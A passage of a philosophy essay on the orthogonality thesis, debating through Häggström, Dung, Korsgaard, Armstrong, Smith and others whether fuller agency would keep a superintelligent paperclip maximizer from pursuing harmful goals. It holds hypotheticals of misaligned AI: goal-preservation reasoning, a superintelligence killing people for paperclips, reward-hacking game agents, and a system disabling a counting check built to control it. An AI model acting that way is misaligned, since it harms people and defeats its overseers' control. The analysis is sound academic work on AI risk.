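The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, since it can do anything we can, and that it might sometimes do so. But he doubts that this reflection would often change the goal.

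His reason is the one behind Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to switch its goal to preserving ecosystems would need a criterion for choosing between the two goals. Its only criterion is the number of paperclips produced, so it would almost always keep its old goal.

A paperclip maximizer may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, its captor will make 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips and look after them. The maximizer calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It has reflected on its final goal, changed it and acted on the new one, all for the sake of paperclips. So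 even a change of final goal doesn't prove that a system has the standpoint Korsgaard is interested in.

Häggström also answers the complaint about AlphaGo+++. He distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be *accessible* to a system: weakly, if the system can consider it, and strongly, if the system can also come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, but intelligence should make false beliefs harder to form. A clever system would find it harder than a foolish one to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström says that for a system that only wants to win at Go, "negative utility" just means winning fewer games. Killing all humans without changing the number of wins would therefore have no negative utility, and the system would be right not to believe otherwise.

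This answer depends on interpreting every evaluative word in terms of the system's own goal. Häggström admits that the words might mean something more objective. Most of his argument fails if there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent system can learn them, and knowing them is enough to make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he doesn't rule it out.

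Häggström also admits some circularity. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the maximizer couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. He replied, much as in Hume's dilemma, that its final goal would then never really have been to maximize paperclips. We could describe the burglar at the window in the same way. But the reply assumes that a system can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

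A constitutivist can also answer Häggström's question about criteria by saying that an agent has a criterion besides its goals, because the standards of agency apply to it whatever it wants. He could accept this and reply that the maximizer isn't an agent in the constitutivist's sense. They would then agree about what the maximizer will do and disagree only about whether to call it an agent.

Häggström and Korsgaard might also describe the same person very differently. Häggström says that one of the best human examples of a maximizer's "wholehearted dedication" is a drug addict who robs his old mother to buy his next shot of heroin. To Korsgaard, this man would look like Plato's tyrant, the slave of a single obsession. Both descriptions could be accurate, since he may be very resourceful in getting heroin and have very little control over whether he pursues it. Berdini would object to calling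 him less of an agent because he lacks that control, but she could agree that resourcefulness and control over what one pursues are different things to measure.

### Five ways to be more of an agent

If we can measure several things, we may not have to identify agency with just one of them. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) gives each system a profile on five dimensions. Two systems can then differ without either having more agency overall. The first three columns of the table summarize Dung's account, and the last applies it to step 3.

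| Dimension | A little of it | A lot of it | Does greater capability raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and keeping to them despite disturbances, as bacteria do | Choosing actions by the value of their likely outcomes | Often, because weighing outcomes helps in new situations |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt | Learning about the world and acquiring goals that no designer intended | Partly, through learning |
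| Efficacy | Acting on a real or virtual environment under human supervision | Acting on the physical world without help | Only partly, since it also depends on what people connect the system to |
| Planning | Learning that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Following coherent plans over long periods | Yes, almost by definition |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Reflecting on more of one's reasons, and revising or endorsing them | Unclear |

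On Dung's account, something with no goal-directedness isn't an agent. Given a minimum of it, the other four dimensions of agency are conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the rest. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, may score high on everything except efficacy. A language model that can only answer prompts also has little efficacy. Letting the same model operate a robot increases its efficacy without making it any cleverer.

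Intentionality is the dimension closest to what Korsgaard has in mind, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples of correct outputs, are not, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output makes possible later. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons.

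A chess program, for example, might find that giving up its queen leads to checkmate in three moves. Given the program's goal, this fact counts in favour of the move, and the program makes the move because of it. Dung accepts this description but classes the behaviour as a sophisticated form of goal-directedness. Acting for reasons, in the sense he takes from Korsgaard among others, may also require a system to represent its reasons *as* reasons, and to approve or reject them. The chess program represents the position on the board, but it doesn't represent why that position matters to its choice of move.

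This dispute matters to step 3. If searching ahead is enough for acting on reasons, better planners are fuller agents in an important respect. But if Dung is right, a system could search ever further ahead without getting any closer to questioning its goal.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* separates intelligence from agency in another way. It measures agency by the variety of situations in which a system can act. On this scale, AlphaZero has very little agency, though it plays chess far better than any person. A cat has a lot, because its hunger gives it something to do almost anywhere, while AlphaZero's only goal is to arrange pieces on a digital board. If its goal were really to win chess matches, it would also try to persuade people to play.

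According to the article, a system can derive new desires only from those it already has, unless something outside it intervenes, such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero could therefore get better at chess forever without developing any wider desires. But the article says that a desire to make as many paperclips as possible is very wide, because almost anything in the world can help or hinder it, so a paperclip maximizer would be a very general agent. Separating capability from agency therefore doesn't help a constitutivist, because the resulting scale still ranks the maximizer near the top.

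AI safety researchers have proposed longer lists of the dimensions of agency. *Agency from a causal perspective* lists eight and says that more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more coherence. Experimenters have since tested that claim on language models.

On any of these accounts, someone who says that more capable systems are more fully agents has to specify which dimension of agency they mean. The claim is safest for planning, but planning binds an agent only to the instrumental principle, which the paperclip maximizer already meets. A standard that ruled out maximizing paperclips would more plausibly come with the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them, and the effect of capability on that ability is the least clear.

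In practice, greater capability may tend to raise this dimension as well. A system that can examine its own reasoning will catch more of its mistakes, so developers who want capable systems have a motive to build in that ability. This is consistent with Dung's claim, which is only that the dimensions are independent in principle. But a system could examine and reject many plans for making paperclips without ever examining the goal of making them.

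## The view that even a full agent can have any final goal

Imagine a system that asks whether its goal of making paperclips is worth pursuing. It checks the goal against everything else it believes and values, finds nothing wrong and continues making them. This system can question its goals, as Korsgaard requires of a self-conscious agent. Some philosophers would deny step 5 of the six-step argument because they think the standards of agency don't exclude this goal or any other. Others allow that the standards might exclude it, but deny that this would keep the system from having it.

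### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, contains the best-known example against step 5. Gibbard's Caligula wants other people to suffer as much as possible, and he is perfectly coherent. We can suppose that he has true beliefs, plans well, never feels pity and keeps the same goal over time.

Korsgaard also requires an agent's principles to be universal, but this needn't rule out Caligula's goal of causing as much suffering as possible. Kant's universality test works best against people who make exceptions for themselves. A man who borrows money on a promise he won't keep, for example, depends on other people keeping theirs. Caligula can will that everyone should cause as much suffering as possible, and if he is devoted enough, he won't mind that some of it will be his own. He may fail the test when he lies to his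 guards about his plans, but that is a fault in his methods rather than his goal, and he wouldn't need to lie if he had enough loyal soldiers.

Sharon Street, who defends the rationality of Hortense's indifference to her Tuesdays, calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. One counts blades of grass and another clasps his hands. On Street's theory, a person's reasons depend on what she already values and on what follows from those values, given the facts. If nothing Caligula values counts against torture, he has no reason to refrain from it. Street accepts this implication, which many philosophers regard as a refutation of her theory.

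Street argues that it is worse to hold the alternative view, that there is a truth about what matters that doesn't depend on what anybody values. Caligula and the grass-counter are as coherent as we are, and just as sure of themselves. She thinks that believing we are the ones who see this truth is like believing we have won the New York Lottery, unless we have some reason to trust our values that doesn't already presuppose them. Critics see no need to treat every coherent set of values as equally likely to be correct. They think someone who values suffering is much less likely to be right than someone who hates it, though Caligula could make the same claim about people who hate suffering.

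It hardly matters for step 5 who is right in this dispute. Street thinks that Caligula makes no mistake. Her critics think he makes a terrible mistake about what matters, but they needn't add that he is a defective *agent*. The same is true of the grass-counter and the paperclip maximizer.

### Reasons that other people can share

Kantians reject both verdicts. They base moral reasons on rational agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, so they have to say what Caligula gets wrong as an agent.

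Korsgaard's best answer is that he treats reasons as private. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) borrows an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that nobody could have a language that only she could understand, because there would be no difference between using a word correctly and merely seeming to. Korsgaard thinks that reasons are public in a similar way. If you call a woman's name in the street, she hears her name and not just a noise, and you have given her a reason to stop, so if she walks on, she is ignoring you.

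Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You would dislike it, but you would also think your tormentor had a reason to stop, because you are a person. The stranger is a person too, so you have the same reason to stop. If Korsgaard is right, Caligula can't understand his victims' reasons without feeling their claim on him.

Korsgaard's critics reply that "public" can mean two things. A reason may be public in the sense that anyone can understand it and judge whether it holds. Wittgenstein's argument, if it works, supports this claim. But Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to capture her queen and use that understanding to stop him. They speak the same language and agree on what counts as a good move, but she doesn't share his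 reasons for capturing her queen. Caligula likewise has to understand what his victims have reason to avoid in order to hurt them effectively.

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard applies the idea to a single person over time. If I plan today to do something tomorrow, my later self must be able to share my reasons, or she will drop the plan. This version is stronger because even a hermit needs reasons she can share with her later self.

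Korsgaard's argument still doesn't show that an agent must share reasons with strangers. My later self can share my reasons because she wants what I want, and two copies of a paperclip maximizer can share reasons in the same way. Korsgaard might call this agreement a lucky coincidence of desires, like the one that holds the democratic soul together, but luck has little to do with it if the maximizer has firmly fixed its goal. To include everyone else, Korsgaard needs something like Petersen's claim that no sharp line separates a system's future selves from other people.

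### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) objects that even if Korsgaard did show that nothing can be a full agent without respecting other people, this wouldn't give anyone a reason to respect them. He makes the point with the shmagent, who doesn't care about being an agent.

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, explains the worry with a made-up game of stealing food from children. The game has rules that settle which thefts are good moves. But playing it wouldn't give you any reason to steal the food, even if you couldn't stop. You would first need an independent reason to obey the rules. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. If agents need some reason from outside agency before its standards have any authority, constitutivism can't explain where reasons come from in the first place.

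Ferrero replies that agency differs from a game in two ways. First, it has the largest jurisdiction. Someone who gives up chess and goes for a walk has left the game, but she is still acting, and so is someone wondering what to do between games. Second, agency is closed under reflection, since asking for a reason to be an agent is already an exercise of agency. Even a person considering suicide is looking for a good enough reason, and if she finds one, she has to keep acting as an agent until she has carried out her plan.

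Enoch revises his objection by imagining a shmagent who can't opt out of agency but takes part half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers that someone can play chess this way, only going through the motions, but that a person who pretends to act is already acting, because she pretends on purpose.

Enoch has also argued that inescapability is irrelevant, because being unable to avoid doing something no more shows that you should do it than actually doing it does. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, thinks this misses Ferrero's argument, which is meant to show only that nobody can raise the question from outside agency. Constitutivists still have to explain why agency's standards have authority, but they can appeal to something other than inescapability.

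Paakkunainen thinks this exchange concerns the wrong question, because constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. The way a hundred objects reflect light can explain why they are all red without any further red thing to explain it. Similarly, facts about agency might explain all our reasons for action without a further reason to be an agent. This seems right, but it only answers an objection to constitutivism. It doesn't establish which reasons agency provides, so Caligula might still have no reason to stop.

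### A system that never took up the question

Ferrero's reply works against anyone who asks why she should be an agent, but an artificial system might never ask. Engineers could build a planner that predicts, calculates and acts but never considers what it has reason to do. It wouldn't have escaped from agency, because it was never an agent in Ferrero's sense, which requires the ability to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them.

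Ferrero thinks that beings like this are harmless to constitutivism, and that if one of them recited the shmagent's speech, we should take it no more seriously than a parrot that had learned the words. This is a fair point about who can win an argument. But people worry about paperclip maximizers because, unlike parrots, they could run a thousand factories.

Ferrero also doubts that a being with no interest in the standards of agency would resemble an agent for long, because we have no basis for expecting more than an accidental likeness. Training can supply that basis, because a system that learned from a vast amount of human writing would produce arguments that look like ours as a result. Philosophers can still dispute whether such a system gives reasons or only produces sentences that look like reasons.

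Leffler describes beings closer to the AI systems in this debate. His *sophisticated shmagents* are intelligent and knowledgeable, and they do something that looks just like weighing reasons. One group, the Martians, act from desires combined with beliefs, as Hume's followers think people do. A Martian looks at the facts, judges that some count more than others and reaches a conclusion, but the categorical imperative plays no part in its psychology. If Korsgaard is right about agency, Martians are not agents and have no reasons, which Leffler finds hard to believe. He concludes that a theory like hers explains at most some of the reasons there are, and so is probably false even about our own reasons.

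A constitutivist has two replies. The first is from Silverstein (2015), who thinks in *The Shmagency Question* that people have greatly overestimated the objection. As Leffler reports his view, only agents can have reasons for action, because only agents can act. Leffler answers that Martians can have something that serves the same purpose. The second reply is that there are several kinds of agent, each with its own norms, as Korsgaard says of people and animals. This reply is awkward when applied to AI, because a paperclip maximizer could then be a kind of agent whose norms permit what it does.

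Leffler also discusses Evan Tiffany's objection that the agency we can't escape is too minimal to support strong norms, while the agency that would support them is escapable. Leffler thinks this begs the question against constitutivists, who hold that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it is demanding. Constitutivists may be right about human beings, but a definition of agency can't determine what engineers are able to build. A very capable system might not meet a demanding definition of "agent", while Caligula and the maximizer would both meet an undemanding one.

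### From standards to conduct

Some people have tried to derive AI safety directly from the standards of agency. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, cites András Kornai, who uses an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth as a starting point for AI morality. Gewirth reasons that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being she needs to act, and must therefore claim a right to them. Her only ground for claiming this right is that she is an agent, so she must grant the same right to every other agent or contradict herself.

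Even if every step is sound, the argument shows what an agent is committed to, not what it will do. People often contradict themselves and carry on. A superintelligent system would probably notice the contradiction, but it would need some reason of its own to care about it. Contradicting itself about rights wouldn't make its predictions about steel prices less accurate.

Constitutivists sometimes make a stronger claim. In Ferrero's outline of the view, a systematic failure to be guided by the requirements of agency amounts to a loss of agency. On this view, a system that ignored those requirements completely would no longer be an agent, so we could not call it a bad one, but it would still keep its factories running.

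To get from standards to conduct, it seems that we need a link between judging that something is wrong and being moved not to do it. Hume thought that no belief could provide this link by itself. Bostrom gives several ways in which the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong:

- Beliefs about what is good might motivate a system, but it might also have standing desires strong enough to override them.
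- A system might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs in question.
- It might not have anything that works like a belief or a desire.

The first seems the most secure, because we know people like this. A smoker can sincerely believe that he ought to quit, be motivated by that belief, and still light another cigarette. Someone could object that a clearer view of the good would motivate him more strongly, and that a perfectly clear view would override any desire. But that is a much stronger claim than the denial of Hume's theory, and it needs its own argument.

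The second is harder to accept when a system is better than people at everything, including ethics. Dung doesn't rely on it, since he is willing to suppose that a superintelligence would know what morality requires.

### The professor who doesn't care

Dung considers an earlier argument of Häggström's that rests on much the same assumptions as the "Moral Realism Tall Order". On this argument, a superintelligence would know the objective moral truths, and knowing them would motivate it to do what is right. The second step relies on *moral internalism*, in its strong form the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.

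These premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths of this kind. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected or leaned against it. Dung remarks that realists are more likely than others to deny internalism, so fewer people accept the premises together than these figures suggest. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might be neither.

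Dung's main reply grants the strong version. The standard challenge to internalism is the *amoralist*, who knows a great deal about morality but doesn't care. We can imagine a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives her friends wise advice, but feels no inclination to follow it herself. Internalists usually allow that there could be such a professor, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. When she says "wrong", she may only mean what other people call wrong.

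Internalism limits what counts as a moral judgement, not what an agent can do. Dung imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips without hesitating. Internalism allows for this, but implies that the system didn't sincerely judge that killing was wrong, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

A realist could reply that the professor is missing some knowledge. If knowing a moral truth requires making a genuine moral judgement, then a system that knew everything would have to make such judgements and, according to internalism, would be motivated by them. But this makes caring part of the definition of knowing everything. The argument gives no reason to think that engineers couldn't build a system that knew everything except moral truths in this sense. Such a system would plan just as well, and it could predict exactly what a sincere moralist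 would say.

Some internalists make a stronger claim than Dung allows. They think that anyone who saw another person's suffering for what it is would be moved, so the professor's indifference shows a failure of perception. This is an empirical claim about how minds work, closer to Railton's hypothesis about learning than to a definition.

### What a denier has to believe

These replies show that certain arguments against the possibility of an intelligent paperclip maximizer fail, but they don't show that one is possible. Armstrong tries to do more, but for a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, which he says is false if taken literally. His exceptions, which resemble Bostrom's, are goals that refer to the system's own intelligence and goals so complex that the system would need twenty years to check what they were. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other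 goal.

He starts with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable way its surroundings might work, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. We can tie the reward to any measurable goal without changing the method. No computer could run AIXI, though one with an enormous amount of time and memory could run some approximations of it.

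To extend the argument to systems that could exist in our world, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like designer to build a realistic system that would pursue the designer's goal. The designer is so intelligent that it would build the best such system possible. But if no realistic system could pursue that goal well, even the best one would be poor, so the argument proves less than it seems to.

Armstrong's argument works better as a list of what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must believe that there is some goal no efficient system in our world can have. It follows that a society with a million years and every resource would fail to build a system with that goal, that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one, and that a well-resourced society highly motivated to achieve the goal couldn't do so. Armstrong thinks this last claim conflicts with everything we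 know about human nature.

A constitutivist could accept the example of the society but question whether making paperclips is its final goal. If a powerful being threatened to destroy us unless we made paperclips, we would make a great many, but our final goal would be to survive. Armstrong, however, counts something as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that standard, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has making ice cream among its goals, and the threatened society has the goal of making paperclips. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend. It also fits the practical worry, since we would care much more about what a powerful system reliably brought about than about why.

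Armstrong even suggests building the threat into the AI system itself. One part would be as intelligent as a person and have survival as its main goal. Another part, which could be quite stupid, would count paperclips and erase the first if there were too few. He offers this design for human-level systems. In a much more intelligent system, the first part would probably find a way to disable the second.

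For superintelligence, Armstrong separates two claims that deniers of this view conflate. *Convergence* is the claim that every superintelligence we could design would end up with one of a small set of goals. *Incompleteness* is the claim only that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. Armstrong thinks Convergence is very unlikely, because it would have to hold even if designers knew about it and did their best to prevent it. He admits that his argument is weaker against Incompleteness. Constitutivists need only Incompleteness. On Smith's theory, for instance, ideal agents can want all sorts of things as long as their desires to help and not to interfere come first.

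His best argument against both claims involves an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions. If we could build one, we could connect it to an ordinary AI system whose goal was to make paperclips. The ordinary system would query the oracle about the outcome of each option and choose whichever led to the most paperclips. The pair would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. So anyone who denies the thesis also has to deny that oracles are possible.

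Someone who expects intelligence to bring good goals with it might well deny this, saying that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would see when its answers were meant for a bad purpose and refuse to give them. But then the ability to predict consequences would have to disappear, or come under the oracle's own control, whenever someone tried to use it for such a purpose. Many programs already predict very well in narrow fields, whatever people use the predictions for, and she would need to explain why this changes as the field gets wider.

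### Possible, easy and likely

Armstrong's argument also helps distinguish at least three theses that people defend under one name. The first is that any level of intelligence can be paired with any final goal. The second is that all such pairings are about equally easy to build. The third is that they are all about equally likely to arise.

Bostrom defends only the first thesis and rejects the second. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI system that counts grains of sand than one with human values, because human values are much more complicated. Armstrong argues that if we could build intelligent systems at all, their intelligence would constrain their goals very little. He is making a claim about what we could build, not claiming that every goal would take the same amount of work. On the third thesis, Armstrong points out that the first human-level AIs will come from particular teams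 using particular methods, and that these will probably aim at a narrow range of goals.

The first thesis could be true even if there were little to worry about, because a cruel superintelligence would still be possible if nearly every superintelligence turned out kind. The danger depends on the third thesis, or on a weaker claim, such as that bad goals aren't very unlikely.

People sometimes look to human history for evidence about which goals an intelligent agent is likely to have. Armstrong lists scientists with very different morals, from Darwin to the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. On the other side, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Both are weak evidence. The Nazis drove out many scientists because they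 were Jewish, so their departure is little evidence about whether intelligence improves people's morals. And even a strong correlation between intelligence and morality in humans might come from how we grow up, which an AI system wouldn't share.

### What rewards can teach

Dung thinks that the way engineers train AI systems is better evidence about the orthogonality thesis. He says that undermining the thesis would require showing that a system can't have or learn certain abilities unless it already has certain final goals. Smith comes close to arguing this by claiming that an ideal knower needs a desire not to interfere with her own inquiries, but most objections to the thesis don't include an argument of this kind.

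Dung argues that reinforcement learning gives us some reason to expect the opposite. Engineers can train a system on nearly any reward function, provided that it gives rewards often enough for the system to learn from them. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to maximize something as simple as the score in a video game.

When engineers choose a system's goal badly, the system can become very good at something pointless. Dung describes game-playing systems that found a way to collect points without playing as intended, for example by going round in circles forever. Their skill didn't lead them to a more sensible goal. But we wouldn't expect a program that knows only one game to consider whether points are worth having, and a defender of Petersen or Railton would say that such reflection begins with much broader abilities.

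Dung leaves this question open. We don't know whether a wide variety of reward functions could train a system to solve the range of complex real-world problems that a superintelligence could solve. If only a few could, that would limit which rewards such a system could have been trained on, and so indirectly limit which goals it could have. He is also unsure how far his argument applies to systems that learn in other ways, since it is harder to say what their final goals would be.

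Such a limit could plausibly arise from training. A system rewarded only for finished paperclips would have to discover physics, engineering and negotiation by chance before those skills earned it much reward. Engineers would probably have to reward it for many different tasks as well, and it might then acquire the goal of doing some of those tasks or of pleasing the people who set them. That would make a pure paperclip maximizer harder to produce and less likely to appear by accident.

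Even if only some goals can produce broad abilities, that wouldn't show that a paperclip maximizer is impossible, because the abilities might still be usable for other goals. Once a system with broad abilities existed, its makers could train it further with a different reward, or use it as Armstrong's oracle. To rule out the maximizer, someone would have to show that the abilities break down when the goal changes. Railton suspects this is true of ethics, but nobody has shown that it happens when the new goal is making paperclips.

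## Whether being more of an agent means being more strictly bound

A constitutivist could accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible and still hold that the standards of agency bind it more strictly than they bind simpler systems. Step 4 of the six-step argument is the claim that constitutive standards bind fuller agents more fully, or that fuller agents conform to them better. Judging either claim requires distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse.

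### Belonging, performing well and being bound

A house that lets in the rain is still a house, and it is still bound by the standard of shelter. The leak changes only how well the house performs. Belonging to a kind, performing well as a member of it, and being bound by its standards are therefore three different things.

Silverstein points out that a false belief can be fully a belief and yet altogether incorrect. He thinks Korsgaard's theory of action allows no parallel case, because on her view behaviour that unifies its agent enough to count as an action is to that extent a good action.

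If belonging to a kind simply meant meeting its standards, no member of the kind could fail to meet them. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, illustrates this with an example from Railton. A metal sample with atomic number 82 isn't gold at all, so it can't be defective gold. Velleman once ran into this difficulty when he suggested that action aims at autonomy. He also thought that autonomy is what makes behaviour an action, so every action would have achieved its aim. He soon dropped the suggestion.

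Korsgaard avoids the difficulty by letting membership come in degrees, but this links membership to both satisfying a kind's norms and being open to evaluation by them. In a footnote, Lindeman mentions a reading of Korsgaard on which satisfying more of the norms makes something more of a member, and being more of a member makes it more open to evaluation by those norms. She doubts that this is the best version of the view, though she thinks it may be Korsgaard's own. This reading is very close to step 4.

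The view is most plausible at the bottom of the scale. If half a cottage has fallen down, we may hesitate to call it a house, and then it seems a little odd to complain about the roof. But we don't hesitate to call an ordinary cottage a house, and the standard that a house should provide shelter applies no more strictly to a palace than to that cottage. Step 4 has to hold at the top of the scale, among systems that are already clearly agents.

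### Four things "more fully bound" could mean

Someone who says that fuller agents are more fully bound might mean any of these:

- More standards apply to them.
- The same standards weigh more.
- More of their conduct falls under the standards.
- They conform to the standards better.

We can test each of these on a robot vacuum cleaner and the superintelligent paperclip maximizer. The vacuum cleaner maps a flat and looks for dirt, and we can suppose for the sake of argument that it wants clean floors.

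Smith's 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* gives some support to the idea that more standards apply to fuller agents. He imagines a fish whose surroundings someone has rigged so that there seems to be food where there is none. The fish tries to eat and gets nothing. It can't think in complicated ways, but we can still fault its picture of the world, because acting on a false picture is not a reliable way to get food. A robot vacuum that mistook a mirror for a doorway would fail by the same standard.

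More sophisticated agents can fail in ways that the fish can't. A man might want to be healthy more than he wants pleasure, but get so carried away by the smell of an unhealthy dish that he eats it. If he could have stopped himself by imagining his mother's disappointment, we can also criticize him for not doing so. Smith thinks that a shark that attacks a swimmer breaks no moral prohibition, because it can't understand that it is harming anyone. A young child who does understand this is subject to the prohibition, though she may have an excuse if she can't yet understand that harming people is wrong.

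So some standards bind the maximizer but not the vacuum cleaner. The maximizer knows that dismantling a hospital for its steel would harm the patients, and it falls under the prohibition because it understands harm. Understanding harm better would not bind it more strictly, just as a doctor who can predict exactly how a wound will heal is no more subject to the rule against stabbing people than anyone else is.

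It also isn't clear that the degree of agency is what matters here. On Smith's theory, every ideal agent wants to help others and not interfere with them, so presumably an ideal shark would too. The actual shark is exempt because it can't understand harm. A vacuum cleaner that somehow understood harm would fall under the prohibition even if it were a poor agent in other ways.

The claim that the same standards weigh more is harder to defend. If the vacuum cleaner overlooks a dusty corner and the maximizer overlooks a large deposit of iron ore, both have failed by the standard of accuracy. The maximizer's mistake may have much larger consequences, but that is because the maximizer controls more, and nobody would conclude that the standard of accuracy is stricter for it.

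We blame a surgeon for mistakes that we would forgive in a passer-by giving first aid. We do so because the passer-by never learned how to give it and so has an excuse that the surgeon lacks, not because the standard weighs more on the surgeon. Smith's treatment of the child shows how a standard can bind two people equally when only one of them has an excuse. A highly capable system may have very few excuses, which makes its failures more blameworthy without making the standard stricter.

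Anyone who still thinks that the standards weigh more has to say what the extra weight depends on. If it depends on how well the system already meets the standards, then criticism has least force against the worst actions, which is Silverstein's complaint about Korsgaard's view. A maximizer could then make every charge against it less serious by damaging its own unity. The weight could instead depend on capacities such as prediction and planning, which a system doesn't lose by behaving badly. This is better, but it needs an argument that these capacities make the standards weigh more rather than merely remove excuses.

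The idea that more of a fuller agent's conduct falls under the standards of agency fits Velleman's theory. A person who drums her fingers is hardly acting, so if she did fewer things idly, more of what she did would be open to assessment as action. Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, describes something similar for belief, using an example from Adam Leite. Someone standing by a door at a convention centre idly notices that everyone coming out has a dog. He has good evidence that the next person will have one too, but if he doesn't care about the question, there is nothing wrong with his having no belief about it. There would be something wrong if he were really curious about the next person and still didn't form the belief.

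Hanson concludes that norms for forming beliefs apply to us only when we are considering the question at issue. She compares this to playing several games of chess at once. You ought to make a good move in each game, but if you leave one, you no longer have to move your queen there, whatever is happening in the others.

The maximizer considers vastly more questions than the vacuum cleaner does, so it has more beliefs to get right. But the same standards apply to each belief, just as a chess master who plays thirty opponents at once follows the same rules as a beginner who plays one. There might also be questions the maximizer never considers, and the standards wouldn't apply to those. Hanson is writing about belief, but if the same were true of goals, a maximizer that never considered whether paperclips were worth making would not violate any requirement to answer that question correctly.

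A constitutivist can reply that some norms forbid moves rather than require them. Hanson thinks that believing a contradiction is already a move in the game, so nobody can break the norm against it while staying out of the game. Similarly, pursuing a goal at everyone else's expense might be a move that the standards of agency forbid, whether or not the system thinks about its goal. This seems to me the constitutivist's best reply, but it shows only that the system has broken a norm.

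The argument reaches step 6 only if fuller agents conform better to the standards of agency. Whether they do depends on how we measure agency. If being more fully an agent means coming closer to meeting those standards, then fuller agents conform better by definition. Smith describes ideal agents as "agents who elude all criticism from the standpoint of reason", so we don't have to study any to find out whether they conform.

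But then defending step 3 requires solving the problem that Smith's theory left open, which is to show that capable systems also come closer to meeting the standards that would rule out the maximizer's goal.

We could avoid this by measuring agency only by prediction and planning. Step 3 would then be true by definition, but step 4 would become the claim that better planners have better goals, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. However we define agency, one of the two steps will contain this claim. To support it, we would still need evidence about how systems develop, or an argument like Petersen's about what a superintelligence would have to work out.

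### Falling below the minimum

So far we have assumed that both systems are agents. But a powerful system that met none of the standards of agency might be an extremely bad agent, or it might not be an agent at all, in which case the standards would not bind it.

The second answer follows from what Lindeman calls the *Threshold Commitment*, the view that a thing must at least partly satisfy its kind's norms to belong to the kind. Korsgaard, for example, thinks an encyclopedia can be so out of date that it is only a compendium of nineteenth-century opinion. This view is attractive partly because it seems to explain why norms matter. A builder who ignores the standards for houses risks building something that isn't a house.

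Lindeman thinks that constitutivists should give up thresholds. Her first argument is about spouses. Spouses can be better or worse, so there must be norms for being a spouse. But nobody becomes a spouse by being good enough at it, and a bad spouse remains one until divorce or death ends the marriage. So constitutivists have to admit either that their theory doesn't explain the norms for spouses or that kinds can have norms without a threshold.

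She also describes an abandoned house so dilapidated that one more fault would take it below the minimum for being a house. Just as it develops that fault, a passing witch conjures a wind that keeps it standing. On the threshold view, it is no longer a house, though it looks just as it did a moment ago. Korsgaard makes such thresholds seem natural by describing a house that gets more and more cracks until it crumbles. Lindeman answers that the crumbling destroys the house, and the cracks only cause the crumbling. We can't save the threshold by saying that the house is still good in that it is standing. Every house is standing, so standing can't make some houses better than others.

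Her remaining objection is about the threshold itself. If a house could become so leaky that it was no longer a house, the demand to keep out the rain would stop applying to it just when it leaked most. For AI, this would mean that a system could become so bad that it was no longer open to criticism as an agent. Silverstein quotes Railton's remark that dismissing such a being as not one of us "is xenophobia, not criticism".

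Silverstein thinks that Velleman's constitutivist theory avoids thresholds, because an action has only to be guided by the aim of self-understanding and needn't achieve it. Lindeman disagrees, and uses Velleman's own example of Freud, who knocked his inkstand off his desk and later realised that he had wanted his sister to buy him a new one. Velleman says that this would have been an action only if Freud had known what he was doing and that knowledge had guided him. Freud would then already have had some of the self-understanding that action is supposed to aim at. Lindeman seems right about this example, though the minimum it implies is low, since a person may know that she is sending an angry email and have very little idea why.

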